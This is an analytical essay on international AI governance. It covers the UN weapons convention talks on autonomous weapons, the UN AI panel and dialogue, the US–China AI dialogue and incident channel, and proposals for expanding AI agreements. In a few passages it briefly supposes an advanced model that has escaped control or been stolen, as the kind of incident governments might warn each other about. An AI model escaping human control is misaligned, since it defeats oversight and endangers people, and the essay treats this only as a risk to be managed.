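An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments disagree about whether such weapons need new law. The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Russia argues that these rules cover autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. Most governments in the talks reply that the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting. The rules depend on a person judging each attack, so if a machine selects the target, it is unclear who made that judgement and who is responsible for a mistake.

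The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that supporters of the landmine ban left in 1996. Its members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), then set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all members. In December 2021, they agreed to instruct the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

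In November 2023 members asked the group for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group had three years, its longest mandate so far. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a speech by the group's Dutch chair, says that members wanted a report by the end of 2026 and preferably a year earlier.

The chair worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised between sessions. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later more than 70 agreed, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The convention's formal process advanced less. Its members' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according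 to Reaching Critical Will, because delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the report as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report does not reflect all the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

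### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is an additional treaty under the convention that binds the states that accept it. Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of one of the conference's main committees, offered a slower version with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

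*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans, and Løvold's later article, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), follows the wording through the week. Løvold is not a neutral observer, because Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, publishes his newsletter. But his account of the result matches the news reports.

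Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year.

| Date in 2026 | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Schialer proposes negotiations, with a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
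| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday 21 November, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to agree to any "negotiations". Whether or not this was true, the position was effective under consensus, like the firm commitments in Miettinen and Vanberg's model. The majority made a series of concessions overnight, and Russia accepted the text only after both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

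The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Members postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted an agreement on binding rules by the end of 2026.

The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The progress since the 2021 instructions is small. The new instructions use the same verb and still require consensus, but the experts must now produce an instrument by a set date, whereas in 2021 they only had to produce "possible measures".

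Consensus also gives a reluctant government more than one veto. Russia used its first on the agenda and its second on the mandate. Russia or the United States can object again to the experts' text, and again when members decide on its legal form. Supporters of a treaty have to succeed at every stage, and a government that stops obstructing at one stage can resume at the next.

### How large is the majority?

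On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the conference, the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution urging the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

Support has grown since the Assembly's first resolution, which passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023. But the opposition has also become stronger. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, and Israel and North Korea abstained. Opposition has grown partly because each resolution has asked for more. The first mainly requested a report from the secretary-general. In 2025 the Assembly asked the convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 the committee called for negotiations.

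A state that votes to negotiate an "instrument" may not support a binding treaty, because an instrument can be voluntary. During the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about 77 percent of its 128 members. A two-thirds vote of all members would take 86, so supporters could have lost 12 of the 98 and still won.

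Both totals may overstate support for a treaty. Lex International names India alongside the United States, Russia and Israel as a key opponent of negotiations, yet India was not among the five countries that voted no in October. A government with doubts can avoid the embarrassment of opposing a popular resolution in New York if it expects others to block the talks in Geneva. If the veto disappeared, some of these governments would have to oppose a treaty openly, and the majority would probably shrink. It could lose many votes and still be a majority, though, and the plastics talks never had a majority this large for their most contested proposal.

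### Leaving the convention, or waiting until 2028

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now look elsewhere. Even Belgium, a supporter of the convention, had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the forum. The convention's members have not agreed on a new protocol since 2003.

Moving the talks to the General Assembly would add 65 states and, more importantly, allow a vote. The Assembly can set the voting rule in the mandate, as it did for the high seas treaty. Russia and the United States could still attend and argue for weaker terms, but they would need allies. The other option is a conference of willing states, like the one that produced the landmine ban. That would probably be faster and would produce a stricter text.

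Neither route would bind the countries that matter most. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes Russia and the United States as top developers of AI weapons that want fewer limits on building them. The landmine ban had the same weakness, but its members could destroy their stockpiles while others watched. A remotely piloted drone may need only a software update to become autonomous, and outsiders cannot see that update.

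Autonomous weapons also put more pressure on rivals to match them than mines do. If an enemy's drones can find and strike targets faster than a human operator can react, a country that keeps a person in charge of every attack may lose more of its forces. A treaty that left out Russia would then put Russia's neighbours under as much pressure as led five of them to leave the landmine ban, and perhaps more.

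The objection is weaker for autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit these outright, and governments might give them up more readily than systems that shoot down missiles or attack tanks, for which speed matters more. A group of willing governments could start with that prohibition. It would do little about other autonomous weapons, but it might establish a norm before those that target people become common. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread.

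It is unclear how many governments would follow. Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in 2025, said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", and the seven that led the effort in November asked for a protocol to that convention. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait until the end of 2028, almost fifteen years after the first expert meeting.

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could use the time to prepare a text, then take it to the General Assembly if the convention's members reject it. Supporters of the 1996 nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty did this successfully. But a text written under consensus will already contain concessions to the governments that later refuse to join. The Arms Trade Treaty's supporters accepted those concessions because reopening the text could have taken years. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons may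 be less willing to do so if the draft does little more than restate existing law.

### A panel and a dialogue on civilian AI

The Assembly has moved faster on civilian AI, where it is seeking much less. In September 2024 the secretary-general's advisory body on AI recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. That month, world leaders promised in the Global Digital Compact to create both. Governments then spent eleven months negotiating the details, and the Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

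The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country or institution. The secretary-general proposes the names after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The panel must review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military AI, and publish a summary report every year. The resolution requires this report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments how likely a danger is but not what to do about it.

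The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026, alongside an existing UN conference on AI, and the second for New York in 2027. At each meeting, the panel presents its findings, participants compare their policies, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. The Dialogue cannot negotiate binding rules, so the most it can produce is a set of shared priorities for governments to take up elsewhere.

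The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American objection alone would have blocked the appointments in the CCW. However, the panel now has to work without the support of the country where many of the leading AI developers are based.

The UN took seventeen months to go from promising a panel to appointing its members. The scientific report from the Bletchley summit reached a full edition in fourteen. The smaller group was faster at a similar task mainly because Britain could appoint a chair and provide staff without negotiating over who should choose the experts. The UN panel's advantage is that governments outside the summits had a say in creating it. They may trust its findings more for that reason, but this will become clear only when some of them dislike the findings.

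### The American and Chinese positions

The United States was once a leading supporter of AI talks in the Assembly. It sponsored the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. China followed in July with a resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, which also passed without a vote. Neither resolution was binding, so the two countries could support each other's texts without committing to anything.

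American policy changed under President Trump. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can control anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what they might become. An organisation that starts by publishing reports may later make rules and send inspectors, and a government that leads in a technology has the most to lose from rules that a majority of other countries writes.

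China presents itself as the defender of a broad approach. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government says it wants the UN to remain the main channel for AI governance and that the new organisation would support the UN's work, particularly by helping poorer countries get access to AI.

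The proposal would combine a broad invitation with a single powerful founder, China. China could pay for an organisation that the UN cannot afford, and developing countries might get computing power and training from it sooner than from a General Assembly resolution. But China would have unusual influence over the staff, the agenda and the early terms, much as the G7 had over its code. If the United States and its allies stayed out, the organisation might have more than a hundred members and still lack half of the countries whose conduct matters most for advanced AI.

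China's support for broad talks also has limits. It may sincerely want every country to take part and still prefer that the talks decide little. It abstained on the Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, and its proposal for the new organisation would not require it to restrict its own developers.

### The case for including everyone

The most quoted evidence for a broader approach is a count in *Governing AI for Humanity*. The advisory body looked at which countries took part in seven recent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the G7's statements and the Bletchley declaration. Only the seven G7 members took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

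The count of 118 countries left out is now somewhat out of date. It implies that about 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined at least one initiative, but 89 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, so at least a dozen of the 118 must have signed something since. The count also depends on the choice of initiatives. The advisory body excluded regional agreements and the UN's own, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. The number might be even higher than 118 if it included countries that endorsed a text without helping to write it.

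Companies sell the same AI systems in dozens of countries, so a US or EU decision about testing or privacy affects users in Nigeria and Peru, whose governments had no part in it. Including those governments is partly a matter of fairness. It is also practical, because governments are more likely to accept and enforce rules they helped to make, as the ratification record of earlier Council of Europe treaties suggests.

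A rule that covers only the countries that lead in AI today may also miss many of the places where dangerous systems will be in use a few years later. A few companies in a few countries develop the most advanced systems now, but the cost of matching any given level of ability tends to fall, and some developers publish models that anyone can download. The founders of the ozone treaty faced the same problem with India and China, but had time to win them over after the treaty took effect. Governments may have less time with AI, because copying a model is much quicker than building a chemical factory.

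The inputs to AI also cross many borders. Taiwanese factories use Dutch machines to make most of the advanced chips, the minerals come from several continents, and developers train their models on text and images from almost everywhere. Workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines label much of the data. An agreement could cover any of these inputs, and none comes entirely from one small group of countries.

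A long supply chain gives many countries an interest in AI, but they aren't all needed for every rule. For controls on advanced chips, the consent of the Netherlands matters far more than that of a hundred countries that neither make chips nor buy many of them. Taiwan's consent matters even more, but it isn't a member of the United Nations, so even the broadest available format leaves it out. The case for breadth is stronger for subjects such as privacy, labour and access, which affect people everywhere, than for limits on training the most powerful models.

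### Authority, delay and bad design

Critics reply that broad talks produce only what their least willing members will accept. The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons is a clear example, but its consensus rule was at least as much to blame as its size. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but its work on civilian AI is just as undemanding because those resolutions do not bind governments and its members have not asked for a treaty.

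In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of institutions for trade, the environment and other subjects to identify two main advantages of a central body. It has more political power than several separate bodies, since governments and companies cannot easily ignore it, and it is more efficient. A small country can afford to send experts to one organisation but not to a dozen, so fragmentation tends to favour rich states even when every meeting is open.

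But Cihon, Maas and Kemp also find that central institutions are slow and brittle. Governments take a long time to create one and to agree on anything within it, as in the later trade rounds. An institution designed for one set of problems may also fail to adapt when the technology changes. They think a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do a lot of good, but that being locked into a bad one could be worse than having none. They don't conclude that fragmentation is better.

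On that view, the UN was probably right to begin with an advisory panel and an annual meeting. Neither hinders a smaller group that wants to go further, and governments can change them without amending a treaty. But they have little of the authority that makes a central body worth having.

The CCW's members gave it legal authority in 1980, along with a practice of deciding by consensus. Any member can now block a change to that practice by withholding consent. Governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons keep returning to the CCW because it is the established forum, and some states that oppose such rules defend it for the same reason.

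## The US–China AI dialogue and the case for starting with two powers

The United States and China can deal with each other directly without waiting for the slower UN process. Their companies develop most of the strongest AI systems, and their presidents met three times between May and November 2026. The two governments have agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on its own developers.

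### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

The two leaders did agree on one point, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy for the United States, which had adopted the same policy in 2022.

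Talks resumed under President Trump, this time led by economic officials. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two trade teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats. The American team, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

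The governments announced the result separately after the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says both sides agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
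| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military action | Xi said the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The different names do little harm while the two sides are only talking. But "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person, so a binding agreement would need to define which systems it covers.

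### What they agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Its only statement on AI is Xi's view that the two countries should cooperate against safety risks. It does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any promise about military AI.

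The account of the military promise comes from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions, a broad one in which humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and a narrower one in which no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If an officer approved an air campaign and an AI system then picked hundreds of targets, that would satisfy the narrower version but probably not the broader one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

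Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks on his return mention a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. The November meeting therefore produced fewer documented results than the 2024 one, when both governments reported the same commitment.

The incident channel is also mostly undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, the public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

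Practical details determine whether a crisis channel works. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, they specified the equipment and the cable route, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The United States and China have had military phone lines for years, but after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

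Neither government has promised to limit the training of new models, test them before release, admit inspectors or share details of its most advanced systems. In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the law scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the talks closer to rules that impose burdens.

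### The case for two

Supporters of starting with two powers argue that an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the AI development that matters. American companies develop the strongest models, and Chinese companies develop the best models that anyone can download. A deal between these two countries could have more effect on the most advanced systems than a deal among a hundred others.

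Two parties also hold fewer vetoes than a larger group. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model of a standoff, when each commitment has an even chance of holding, two players reach a deal in 75 percent of rounds, compared with 50 percent for three. But two parties cannot remove the veto by changing the voting rule, as a larger group can.

Free-riding is also less of a problem in a two-power deal. If either the United States or China left, the deal would end, so neither could expect the other to keep restraining itself alone.

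A US–China deal might also remove a reason for developers to rush. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. If fear of falling behind the other country keeps developers from slowing further, each country gains more from a limit on both than from a limit on itself alone.

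### What delay costs

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It expresses the length as the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated in November that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the horizon grows over a negotiation of *m* months by a factor of

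2^(m/3.6).

The last column of the table uses a slower doubling time of seven months, which METR had estimated in early 2025.

| Length of negotiation | Months | Doublings at the current pace | Growth in time horizon | Growth at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Council of Europe treaty | 25 | 6.9 | About 120 times | 12 times |
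| Three-year talks | 36 | 10 | About 1,000 times | 35 times |

METR put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. After ten doublings, it would be nearly 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. At the slower pace, it would be roughly 950 hours, or about six months. Either way, delegates would finish writing rules for systems very different from the ones they had in mind when they started.

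The larger figure is not a reliable forecast, because a trend this steep may not last three years. A thousandfold increase in the length of software tasks also would not necessarily make AI a thousand times more dangerous. But the calculation shows why a delay that was tolerable for mercury or the high seas could be harmful for AI.

It also means that a quickly written agreement helps only if governments can change it quickly. At the current pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a threshold that members revised annually would usually be out of date. Horizons would triple even during the six-month wait in the ozone treaty's fast procedure.

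The talks have also not been fast so far, even with only two parties. Thirty months passed between the Geneva and Shenzhen meetings, longer than 57 countries and the EU took to write the Council of Europe treaty. Much of that gap was due to a change of president and a trade dispute, and the two sides were not negotiating continuously, but a small group still saves time only when its members want to bargain.

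### Shallow terms

Rivals tend to agree on measures that require the least change from them. A 2012 US defence directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so Bessent's military pledge probably changes little in the United States. Three weeks before he announced it, the United States had voted at the UN against starting negotiations on autonomous weapons.

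Some analysts doubt that either power has an incentive to go further. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump said that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control.

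In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the threat of retaliation deters cheating, but with AI, retaliation might come too late. If one country secretly ignored a limit for a year while the other kept to it, the cheater's systems could be handling tasks ten times as long by the time anyone found out. That is a strong reason to refuse a deep agreement without good verification, but it doesn't rule out less demanding steps, such as warning a rival that a dangerous model has escaped control or reached criminals, which can protect both countries without slowing either.

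Trade disputes can also interfere with the talks. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Because the same officials handle trade and AI, they could exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, or suspend the AI talks if the trade talks went badly.

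### No referee, and too few at the table

A training run leaves no fallout for other countries to detect, unlike the nuclear tests banned in 1963. If Washington accused a Chinese laboratory of exceeding a limit, Beijing could deny it, and nobody else would have the access or authority to check. Bessent has already alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models played a role in cyberattacks, and an alert about such a model could look like an accusation or an attempt to gather intelligence.

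Two-party talks also lack a third party to propose an awkward compromise, as a Swedish delegate did in the ozone talks. The United States and China could give a similar role to a trusted outsider such as Singapore. Singapore belongs to the network of institutes that test advanced models, so it could help check claims about a system. But each government would first have to give foreign experts access to its most valuable technology.

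Countries outside the talks would also object to being left out. Many governments already object to rules written without them, and that objection is a large part of the argument for a UN process. The excluded countries could not block a two-power agreement, but they could decline to join it and host developers who wanted to avoid its limits.

Some of these countries are also essential to enforcement, because a deal that relied on tracking chips would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, and South Korea, which makes much of the memory. APEC is one of the few forums that includes Taiwan alongside the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. *APEC live* (2026), Nikkei Asia's running report, quotes Taiwan's representative at the summit, Stan Shih, calling Taiwan an "indispensable partner in the progress of global AI". Yet the leaders' statement encouraged only the "voluntary exchange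 of good practices", so having most of the chip makers present was not enough to produce a rule.

### Are small groupings losing their appeal?

Some sceptics think the best years of small groupings are already over. They cite the Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, which did not hold the leaders' summit that India was due to host in 2025. The G7's retreat from climate policy also fits this view. Small groups need little formal organisation, so they can fade as soon as one or two leaders lose interest.

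This is a better argument against relying on groups of friendly countries than against talks between rivals. The United States and China will still have reason, perhaps more reason, to manage an AI crisis if their leaders dislike each other. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi held their first three-way summit with Russia's president, so great-power meetings were becoming more common in 2026. Nikkei Asia's report of their joint statement covers energy, nuclear weapons, the UN and the International Criminal Court, but not AI.

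However, the dialogue depends heavily on Trump and Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem." There is no treaty, so a successor could drop the arrangement without having to withdraw from one. Regular meetings between technical staff, with a named office on each side, would make that less likely.

### Three ways to bring in other countries

Even supporters of a two-power start usually want it to grow, but the American government, at least publicly, does not. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi wanted to continue the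 dialogue and work together to prevent misuse, which is more welcoming but doesn't commit China to admitting anyone else.

Three proposals for widening an AI agreement start with different countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute start with the United States and China and fixed limits. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies attract members by sharing the benefits of AI. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori and colleagues propose that other countries begin without the United States or China.

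| | Who starts | Entry terms | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Accept a ceiling on AI training and the tracking of chips | Both powers want to stop at the same point |
| O'Keefe | The United States and its allies | Regulate advanced AI at home and help keep its inputs from unsafe developers outside | Outsiders still need the members' chips and models |
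| Amadori and colleagues | Middle powers | Give up superintelligence, accept monitoring and restrict trade with countries that refuse | Members would risk a dispute with Washington or Beijing |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, well below what leading models already need. Anyone who owns a group of chips equivalent to 16 or more Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Because the terms are fixed, the founders don't have to renegotiate them with each newcomer, and each newcomer knows what the others have accepted. But the terms are so strict that the hard part is persuading the founders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They also warn that new training methods could make the limits less effective, so the terms might not stay fixed for long.

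A softer version of open accession could start with the incident channel. Any country that hosts advanced developers could join if it promised to send warnings as well as receive them. This would require little of newcomers and would protect countries that an escaped or stolen model might harm. But a warning can reveal a security flaw, so each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak.

Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, O'Keefe's plan denies outsiders something they want. Chips suit this purpose because a few countries control their production. But the leverage they provide over China may be weakening. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few Nvidia H200 chips as they tried to build their own supply, although he thought they were many years behind. Models are a weaker inducement, because a government that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese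 one. Withholding models would work only if China joined in.

The plan by Amadori and colleagues has the opposite problem. It needs no consent from either power at the start, and its potential members include the countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Together, these countries could slow both powers considerably. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, so the countries with the most influence over chips also have the most to lose by using it. The United States and China also account for more than 40 percent of world output, so a coalition without them could not threaten anything as serious as the ozone treaty's trade ban.

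Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has argued for a less confrontational version. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers that were not at the table would be "on the menu", and he described working with like-minded democracies on AI to avoid depending on the great powers or the largest technology companies. Such a coalition could pool computing power, test models together and set common conditions for selling AI in its markets. Foreign developers would have a commercial reason to meet those conditions if the combined market was large enough. The coalition could not stop an American or Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model, but it could test rules and train inspectors in case the two powers later decided they needed them.
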